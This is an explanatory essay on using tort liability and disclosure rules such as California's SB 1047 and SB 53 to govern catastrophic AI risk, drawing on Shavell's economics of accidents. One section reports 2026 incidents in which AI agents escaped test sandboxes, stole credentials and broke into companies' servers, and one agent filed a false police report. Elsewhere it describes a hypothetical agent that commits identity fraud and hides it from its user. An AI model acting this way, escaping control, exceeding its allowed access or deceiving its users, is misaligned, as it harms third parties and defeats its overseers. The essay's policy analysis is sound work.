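# Liability and Transparency Rules as Ways to Govern Catastrophic AI Risk

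## Liability rules, disclosure rules and the harms in question

Governments can use liability rules and disclosure rules to try to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence (AI). A liability rule makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, usually at the end of a lawsuit, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand. A disclosure rule makes a developer publish what it knows about the dangers of its systems and about its safeguards, or report it to an authority. A policy that relies on disclosure rules is usually called a transparency policy. Both kinds of rule leave the choice of precautions largely to the company. Two California bills, one from 2024 and one from 2025, made the relative merits of the two approaches a subject of debate in AI policy.

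### California's two bills

California's rules for AI companies matter well beyond the state because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading ones, according to *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener about extreme risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) quotes Wiener as calling the earlier bill "more of a liability-focused bill" and the later one more about transparency.

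That label is a slightly misleading shorthand. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) empowered the state's Attorney General to sue developers who broke the bill's own duties, but it gave the victims of an AI accident no new right to sue. The main duties were to take reasonable care that models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and not to release a model that did. The Attorney General could ask the court for an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs. If the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model would have risked a penalty of up to $100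 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted this liability onto users, and it required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid it.

These provisions would have made a developer liable for breaching a duty rather than for harm itself. A developer that took reasonable care would have owed nothing under the bill, even if a disaster occurred. One that created an imminent threat could have faced a penalty before anyone was hurt. Much of SB 1047 concerned disclosure. It would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

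In his veto message, Newsom faulted the bill for singling out large and expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and for lacking an empirical basis. He did not mention liability, and he asked for "severe consequences for bad actors", so it is hard to read the veto as a rejection of holding developers liable. But *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes the liability provisions as among the most disputed parts of the bill, and attributes the turn to transparency in the state bills of 2025 partly to that controversy.

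SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new model, and to report serious incidents to the state. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it counts as large if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Late amendments had lowered that cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The cap does not limit what a victim can win in court, because the act leaves every duty under other law in place. California therefore added disclosure duties without changing liability, so it is necessary to know what existing liability law provides.

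### How a tort claim works

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay people one has wrongfully harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers who prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm as a test. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose it also wipes the records of a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. To win an ordinary claim, the hospital must prove four things.

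The plaintiff must first show that the developer owed it a duty. This is usually the easy part, since US tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and the duty extends to anyone foreseeably at risk, even without a contract. The plaintiff must then show a breach, meaning that the developer's precautions fell below the standard of care the court requires. Courts consult earlier cases and expert opinion to decide this, and a company that has ignored a safety statute or the common practice of its industry is at a serious disadvantage. (SB 1047 might have helped victims in this way, even though it would have given them no claim of their own.) The breach must also have caused the loss. If a criminal had used the model to make the worm, the developer could argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. That argument tends to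 succeed only where the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard for a company to argue if it has published warnings about misuse of its own models. Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises, which mostly means bodily injury or harm to property, so a model that helped to distort an election might do great harm without giving anyone a claim.

Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a hospital suing an AI developer would still have to prove that the developer's activity caused its loss, but the developer's precautions, however good, would be no defence. The economist Steven Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying negligence has to determine both how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took, whereas under strict liability it need only observe the harm. This makes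 the court's task considerably easier when specialists disagree about which precautions are best, as they do with AI.

Strict liability is nevertheless the exception, and courts keep it mainly for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but judges are reluctant to add new activities and typically decline to apply the doctrine to a dangerous object once it has left its maker's possession. Product liability law is separate and, in many states, stricter than plain negligence, but most courts that had considered the question by 2024 did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. There was little if any case law on general-purpose AI models at that time, so much of this is prediction.

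A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to equal the loss. Courts may award punitive damages beyond that to punish or deter especially bad conduct. Economists instead justify them as a way to make up for cases in which injurers escape liability. If injurers are held liable for only one in four of the accidents they cause, damages equal to the harm will lead them to take too little care. Damages of four times the harm correct this by making the amount they expect to pay equal to the harm they cause.

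### What a disclosure rule asks

The state can enforce a disclosure rule even when no one has been harmed, because the violation is the failure to disclose or the false statement itself.

Disclosure rules also differ from what people usually mean by AI safety law. Consider the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run a copy. A prescriptive safety rule would specify how the developer must protect the weights. A licensing regime would bar the developer from training or releasing the model until an official was satisfied with the protections. A pure disclosure rule requires only that the developer describe its protections truthfully, even if they are weak. SB 53 is not quite a pure disclosure rule, because it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write and publish, but no official decides whether those frameworks are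 adequate.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it does not cover help that consisted of information already public in much the same form. The earlier SB 1047 set its threshold at "mass casualties", which it did not define, or at $500 million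 of damage from certain kinds of incident.

These figures set a minimum but no maximum, so they cover very different events. An attack that ruins $1.2 billion of electrical equipment is a catastrophe under the statute, yet a large AI company could pay for it out of a year's income. An accident a thousand times as large would exceed what almost any company could pay. Some losses cannot be compensated however much the defendant owns. A court can help the families of the dead by awarding them money, but it cannot compensate the dead themselves. After human extinction, there would be no plaintiff and no court. An argument about liability that is sound for the $1.2 billion attack may therefore be worthless for extinction, and much of the disagreement over these instruments comes from people having harms of different sizes in mind.

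### Harm to strangers

Developers have some reason to be careful even without a law requiring it. Customers who understand that a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to reduce the risk. Shavell notes that if customers understood the risks perfectly, their purchasing decisions would make sellers as careful as liability would. The hospital in the example is not a customer, so it cannot refuse to buy or bargain for a lower price, and before the accident neither it nor the developer knew that it would be the one harmed. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The legal counterpart is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers and so have no contract with the developer. Most of the harms that the statutes list as catastrophic would fall chiefly on third parties.

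A hypothetical developer has $50 billion that victims could recover through the courts, and it earns $20 billion a year on sales of $40 billion. Each year, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its models causes an accident costing $1 trillion, nearly all of it borne by third parties. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

For Shavell, society's goal in such a case is to minimize the sum of spending on care and expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost).

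- Without the precaution, care costs nothing and expected harm is 1/1,000 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The total is $1 billion.
- With the precaution, care costs $200 million and expected harm is 1/2,000 × $1 trillion, or $500 million a year. The total is $700 million.

The precaution costs $200 million a year, or 1% of the developer's yearly margin, and prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, so the developer ought to take it. But if the law gives third parties no claim and the developer considers only its own finances, it will see almost no return on that money.

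The calculation treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Anyone who thinks it is worse, as people who buy insurance evidently do, will value the precaution at more than $500 million. The conclusion depends more on the probability of the accident. The precaution is worth its $200 million cost only if the yearly chance of the accident without it is above 1 in 2,500. At 1 in 10,000, it would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, and society would do better to spend the money on something else. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate this probability.

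### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives the standard account of when a society should leave a danger like this to lawsuits and when it should regulate the activity directly. In that account, the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

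One reason to prefer liability is that a company often understands its own activity better than the authority does. A company that expects to pay for accidents can use what it knows to decide how much care to take, while a regulator who knows less will demand too much care or too little. AI developers know their models better than any agency does, which favours liability. But this advantage is only relative. In the running example, the developer might know more than the state and still be unable to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

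Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason to favor required precautions over liability. A company with $50 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, so the threat of having to pay that much is mostly empty. A rule requiring the company to take a $200 million precaution does not depend on its having $1 trillion.

The chance that those responsible for harm will never be sued also favours regulation over liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A trillion-dollar accident would almost certainly be noticed, but it could still be hard to prove which company's model had contributed and whose hands it had passed through.

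Administrative cost favours liability where accidents are rare, because courts have nothing to do until somebody is hurt, and a regulator must be paid every year. (Once the courts do start work they are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.)

Although each side has two considerations in its favour, inability to pay outweighs the rest for the accident in the example, since neither good information nor low court costs will make a company fear damages it can never be made to pay in full. Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents belong mainly to tort law, and that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints as well. For frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues likewise prefer administrative regulation if they must choose, with tort law filling the gap until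 regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards.

Disclosure rules transfer from the company to outsiders some of the knowledge on which the first of the four tests depends. They fit neither of the categories that Shavell compared, because they do not make the developer pay for harm and no authority decides how much care it must take. A developer can comply without having anything near $1 trillion, and it need not spend the $200 million unless someone who reads the disclosure can force it to.

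## How the threat of lawsuits affects an AI developer's precautions

A disclosure rule cannot by itself make a developer buy the $200 million precaution, but the threat of a lawsuit might. How it might do so is easier to follow if we first assume that the developer could pay whatever a court awarded. That assumption is false for a $1 trillion accident, which matters a great deal.

### The developer's calculation

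A developer that cares only about money will compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to avoid. The precaution is worth buying if:

*cost of precaution < fall in the probability of an accident × probability of being held liable × damages*

If developers are strictly liable, victims always sue and win, and awards equal the harm, then a developer will buy a precaution that costs $200 million and prevents $500 million a year in expected harm, because it would otherwise have to pay for that harm. Society would make the same choice, but the developer knows its own models better. The incentive exists before anyone is hurt, because companies respond to the expectation of liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) stresses this point in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and the awards themselves matter only because they make that expectation credible.

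The threat of lawsuits is weaker when the developer is less likely to be held liable. If victims could make the developer pay after 40% of accidents, the precaution would save the developer $200 million a year, exactly what it costs. Below 40%, a developer that follows its financial interest won't take the precaution.

### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

Under negligence, a court must first decide whether a careful developer would have taken the precaution. One well-known test, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Here the precaution costs $200 million and would prevent $500 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. A developer that takes it owes nothing, even if the accident happens. The developer's expected yearly costs are then as follows.

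| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain from buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $200 million | –$200 million |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $700 million | $300 million |
| Negligence | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million |

Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive, because taking the precaution removes all of its liability instead of half. (In the table, a negligent developer is assumed to pay for every accident, including those the precaution would not have prevented. If courts could identify and exclude those accidents, the gain under negligence would also be $300 million.) But this incentive exists only for precautions that a court knows about and would have demanded. A developer that invents a safeguard courts don't know about gains nothing from it in a negligence case, while under strict liability it gains from any safeguard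 that works. This is a serious argument for strict liability, because many of the safeguards people want for AI do not exist yet.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much dangerous activity they allow. Suppose the developer could let its models act on the internet without supervision. This would earn it $300 million a year but add $500 million a year in expected harm to third parties, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead and keep the $300 million, because a developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes no damages. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and could expect to lose $200 million a year, so it would drop the plan.

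According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), courts probably would not find a developer negligent for deciding to build an AI system, though in principle they could. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to similarly ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, and to ignore whether they should have built the system at all.

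Van der Merwe and colleagues object that strict liability can also deter projects whose total benefits exceed their costs. If unsupervised models brought the public $400 million a year of benefits that the developer could not charge for, the plan would be worthwhile on balance, but strict liability would still lead the developer to drop it. Weil answers that governments should subsidise such benefits directly, because excusing developers from paying for the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy. This is right in theory, but it requires a government that can identify the benefits and pay for them.

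### Where the chain can break

Proving breach is hard when no settled standard exists. Courts rely on industry custom and expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading technical experts have close professional and social ties to the companies they would be judging. Product liability avoids this problem less than its reputation for strictness suggests. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* that the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance for judges treats a defective design much as negligence law would, by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness.

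Judges have a good deal of freedom in deciding whether an injury was foreseeable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair or undesirable to make the defendant pay. Some courts have also protected gun makers from liability for clearly foreseeable misuse, partly because they feared the consequences of allowing such suits. Courts in other states have let similar suits proceed. A developer whose model helps a criminal might therefore be liable in one state but not in another.

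Causation becomes harder to prove with each person who stands between the developer and the victim. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides this from the user, who is innocent. The developer may also escape liability, because the victims must identify a specific precaution that it neglected and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

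Delay weakens the threat of a lawsuit even when the victim is sure to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues put the time from filing to final judgment at several years and sometimes decades. For a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, $500 million payable in ten years is equivalent to about $193 million today. Unless courts add interest, a ten-year delay is enough on its own to make the precaution cost the company more than it saves. Settlements also slow the development of the law, because most good claims settle before judgment and judges get few chances to say what the law requires of AI developers.

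Some victims never sue because they do not know that a model was involved. Others do not sue because the harm, though large in total, was a small loss for each of them. The effects of such obstacles multiply, so if victims can trace 70% of accidents to the developer and win half of the resulting cases, the probability of liability is 35%, and the precaution saves only $175 million.

The last problem would remain even if courts worked perfectly. Weil (2024) observes in *The limits of liability* that safety research is a public good, because rivals can use a company's discovery without using it up, and it is hard to stop them. Suppose that four developers each run the same risk as the one in the example, and that $600 million a year of research would halve the risk for all of them. The research is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $500 million to each developer, because each is liable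 only for its own accidents. None of them will therefore pay for it alone.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues draw on most of these weaknesses when they give tort law a supporting role behind regulation. They still value it because courts can judge each case on its merits when rules are out of date, and because a company will find it harder to lobby the judges of fifty states than a single agency. They also think tort law gives companies a reason to obey regulations, since a violation is strong evidence of negligence.

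Weil wants the roles reversed, with liability at the centre and regulation filling the gaps. In Weil's view, the underlying problem is that developers take risks at other people's expense, and the direct remedy is to make the developers pay. A tax could do this for carbon emissions, because their contribution to climate change is fairly easy to measure. Nobody can measure how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds, but AI accidents, unlike climate damage, will often be traceable to someone. Regulators would also have to judge the risk before anything had gone wrong, whereas a jury would have at least one failure to examine. And regulation works best at spreading safety practices that already exist, but no known practice makes a very capable system safe.

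Weil, like van der Merwe and colleagues, favours legislation to repair tort law. Weil accepts that judges move too slowly and wants legislatures to impose strict liability in advance, along with punitive damages after warning incidents, meaning smaller accidents whose cause could also have produced a catastrophe. Weil concedes that a developer cannot be held liable for publishing research that helps rivals catch up and so pushes the leaders to rush. Weil also concedes that liability has little effect on governments or on foreign companies with few assets in the country.

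They differ most over whose estimate of the risk should count. Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, because nobody has to settle the disagreement beforehand. A court can wait until after an accident, but a developer has to decide what to spend on precautions before one, and it will use its own estimate. A developer that puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 1,000 will value the precaution at $50 million and reject it, even if it is certain that victims would sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies least worried about their models will release them most eagerly, so the market may favor overconfident developers. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would bring in an insurer to judge the risk more cautiously. If no insurer can estimate it either, the case for some mandatory precautions looks strong.

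Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, would keep the states out of AI liability altogether. In Weil's summary, Frazier argues that norms for AI are still forming, that judges and state governments lack technical expertise, and that fifty versions of the law would stifle innovation and burden small developers most. Frazier supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate struck out. Weil replies that strict liability prescribes no conduct, so companies would not have to follow different rules in each state. This reply does not apply to negligence, on which states can diverge widely, as the disagreement over gun makers shows.

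Ball is concerned about how liability affects an industry. Several new technologies, including COVID vaccines and commercial rocket launches, developed under legal protection from lawsuits, and software has flourished under contracts in which users accept it as is. Ball compares tort cases to a casino and suggests that AI systems acting for the developer and the customer could negotiate a contract for each use, with the developer shielded from tort claims in return. A reader of the essay objected that the main dispute concerns injured people who have no contract with anyone. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would not take part in the negotiation, and Ball says the scheme probably would not cover catastrophes.

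### What studies of medicine have found

The best evidence on how defendants respond to liability comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the US military, where active-duty soldiers could not sue military hospitals for negligent treatment but their relatives could. When some base hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian ones, where anyone could sue. Comparing these groups, the paper estimated that immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found more support for liability. In five states that capped damages for pain and suffering in the mid-2000s, avoidable hospital complications gradually became more common than in states without new caps.

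*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened after faulty jaw implants bankrupted their manufacturer around 1990. Patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied the material, and these companies began refusing to sell to implant makers. Patenting of implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. An AI developer also supplies other businesses, and it might respond to liability by withdrawing its models from hospitals and power companies. This could be prudent or wasteful, depending on how safe the models are.

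These studies concern common injuries, and patients soon sue a hospital that grows careless. A developer facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year gets no such warning from lawsuits. Ball thinks that managers tend to ignore such extreme risks, and that liability alone gives them only a weak reason to consider them.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues discussed a model escaping from a test as a hypothetical, but it happened in July 2026. According to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026), OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. The agents used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, stole login credentials, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment,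 infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems. By September 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) listed four incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

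Duty is easy to establish in a negligence claim here, since a company that tests hacking agents foreseeably endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. Causation is also simpler to prove than usual, because no customer or criminal played a part in causing the damage.

Breach is more open to argument, at least for OpenAI, which can argue that nobody could have guarded against an unknown flaw. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, answers this in the lawsuit the state filed on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that during testing OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. If this is true, the failure was in the monitoring, and the unknown flaw is a much weaker excuse. Anthropic's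 misconfiguration looks like an ordinary human mistake, the kind that negligence law handles well.

Damage is the weakest element because nobody was injured, and an intruder who reads or copies files has not clearly damaged property in the sense tort law usually requires. Statutes can fill some of this gap. California's computer crime law, for instance, lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking it after an intrusion, but the sums are likely to be tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

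The plaintiffs in the three main lawsuits are a state and several nonprofits, and none of the suits is an ordinary claim for damages. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first on 29 September, asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and OpenAI's obvious defence is that its agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI knew its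 agents were running without proper safeguards, perhaps because barring the defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police, and seeks a court order rather than money.

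California's own case is the only one of the three that seeks financial penalties. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that every major AI company has had the same problem, and that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. California wants a court order, repayment of money that people lost, and $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. Any deterrent effect will come mainly from the court order, the repayments, the legal costs and the bad publicity.

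### The law at the end of 2026

The Trump administration has treated existing liability law as a reason not to write new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, takes the same view. In October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, without saying what would happen if they did not.

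Bessent's principle is close to Weil's, but Bessent assumes that existing law already makes creators liable. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), legal experts say that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what agents do, and few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how it shares the blame with its customers. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and it is hard to find a human who intended what an agent did on its own initiative. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Anyone who prefers liability to regulation therefore has reason to want new liability legislation.

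Congress has two proposals for holding AI developers liable. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. It would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). This would replace the law's intent requirement with something close to negligence, so courts would have to decide which measures are reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House, according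 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove negligence by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, or its link to the harm, once the victim has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer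 can usually escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may be quite useful to AI developers.

The directive covers death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, but only if the victim never used the data for work. Only individuals can claim. A patient injured by a defective AI system could sue under the directive, but a hospital that lost its records to an escaped worm or a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

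## When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

A lawsuit cannot take more from a company than the company has. A developer with $50 billion therefore loses as much from an accident that costs $50 billion as from one that costs $1 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applies the term to anyone whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, including large companies. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who risks causing $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000.

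### How limited assets weaken the threat

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the harm the accident would do. Society does best when the injurer chooses the *x* that minimizes

*x + p(x) × L*

A strictly liable injurer with only *y* to lose, and no special aversion to risk, will instead minimize

*x + p(x) × y*

When the injurer's assets *y* are smaller than the loss *L*, any reduction in risk is worth less to the injurer than to society, so the injurer takes too little care. Shavell proves that an injurer with assets below some threshold takes no care, and that above that threshold care rises with assets.

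The $200 million precaution lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Since the developer can lose at most $50 billion, strict liability makes the precaution worth 1/2,000 × $50 billion, or $25 million a year, to the developer. That is an eighth of its cost and a twentieth of its value to society.

If victims can always prove their case, we can work out how large the developer's assets *A* must be before it will buy the precaution:

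- Strict liability: (1/1,000 – 1/2,000) × *A* > $200 million, so *A* > $400 billion.
- Negligence: 1/1,000 × *A* > $200 million, so *A* > $200 billion.

The thresholds differ because taking the precaution only halves the developer's 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything under strict liability, but eliminates it under negligence. Shavell's general result is similar. At some asset levels below the harm they might cause, injurers take full care under negligence but too little under strict liability.

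Negligence would lose this advantage if courts excused a careless developer from paying for accidents that the precaution would not have prevented, because its threshold would then also be $400 billion. If victims could prove only 40% of their cases, the thresholds would rise to $1 trillion under strict liability and $500 billion under negligence. The choice of rule hardly matters for the developer in the example, since even if victims could prove every case, negligence would make the precaution worth only $50 million to it.

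Limited assets also weaken strict liability's power to discourage activities that do more harm than good. In the earlier example, letting models act on the internet without supervision would earn the developer $300 million a year but cause $500 million in expected harm. If that harm came from an additional 1 in 2,000 chance of a trillion-dollar accident, a developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay only $25 million more in damages, so it would go ahead.

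The effect is stronger for safeguards that make an accident smaller instead of less likely. In an essay for Noema, Weil points out that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm once the damages are large enough to bankrupt it. A safeguard that reduced the damage from the trillion-dollar accident to $100 billion would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year but would save the developer no money.

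A company that expects an accident would bankrupt it does have one added incentive to spend on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that victims cannot collect money the company has already spent on precautions, which makes those precautions effectively cheaper for the company. But this saving applies only if the accident happens, so on the $200 million precaution it is worth about $100,000 a year.

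### Which developers could pay

Trout asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for a single company. The answers, from mid-2025, varied widely.

| Developer | Finances in Trout's estimate | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly |
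| xAI | Valuation of $80 billion, annualized revenue of $100 million, backing from Elon Musk | Probably |
| OpenAI | Valuation of $300 billion, revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | Uncertain |
| Anthropic | Valuation of about $60 billion, annualized revenue of about $2 billion | Doubtful, unless investors put in more money |
| Cohere, Imbue, Mistral, Scale AI | Annualized revenue from under $10 million to about $900 million | Probably not |

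A high valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Trout observes that most of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff. Creditors cannot seize employees, and California does not enforce contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor. Investors who had paid for a share of future growth might rescue the company after a disaster, or might sell what they could and leave.

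The start-ups' figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI expected its revenue to more than triple in 2025, and Trout predicted that the start-ups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. Growth like that could determine whether a company can pay $20 billion, but catastrophes can cost far more. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no AI company could pay.

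Liability can still give a company enough incentive to take the precaution even if the company could not pay for all the damage. The thresholds above were $200 billion and $400 billion, and in mid-2025 the four largest companies each had a market value of more than $1 trillion. Their shareholders had enough at stake for the threat of liability to justify the $200 million precaution, provided that victims could usually prove their case and reach the parent company's assets. The threat is much weaker for a smaller developer running the same risk.

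Trout doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. Shavell's model counts only what an injurer owns today, leaving out future profits and other things a company loses in bankruptcy. If owners discount future income at 10% a year, a business that earns $20 billion a year is worth about $200 billion to them. If the developer in the example stood to lose that much, strict liability would make the precaution worth $100 million to it, and negligence would make it worth $200 million, exactly its cost. Even this probably overstates the law's effect, because a developer that had caused $1 trillion of damage might lose its business whatever the courts did.

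Trout considers the race for market share and founders' overconfidence at least as important. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. That seems plausible for sums of this size, but it is weaker evidence about accidents costing $1 trillion, where the harm would exceed the developer's assets by much more.

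### Evidence from polluters and oil producers

A wealthy company can make itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary, a legally separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary cannot pay for the harm it does, the parent usually loses only what it invested. (SB 1047 contained a provision against this.)

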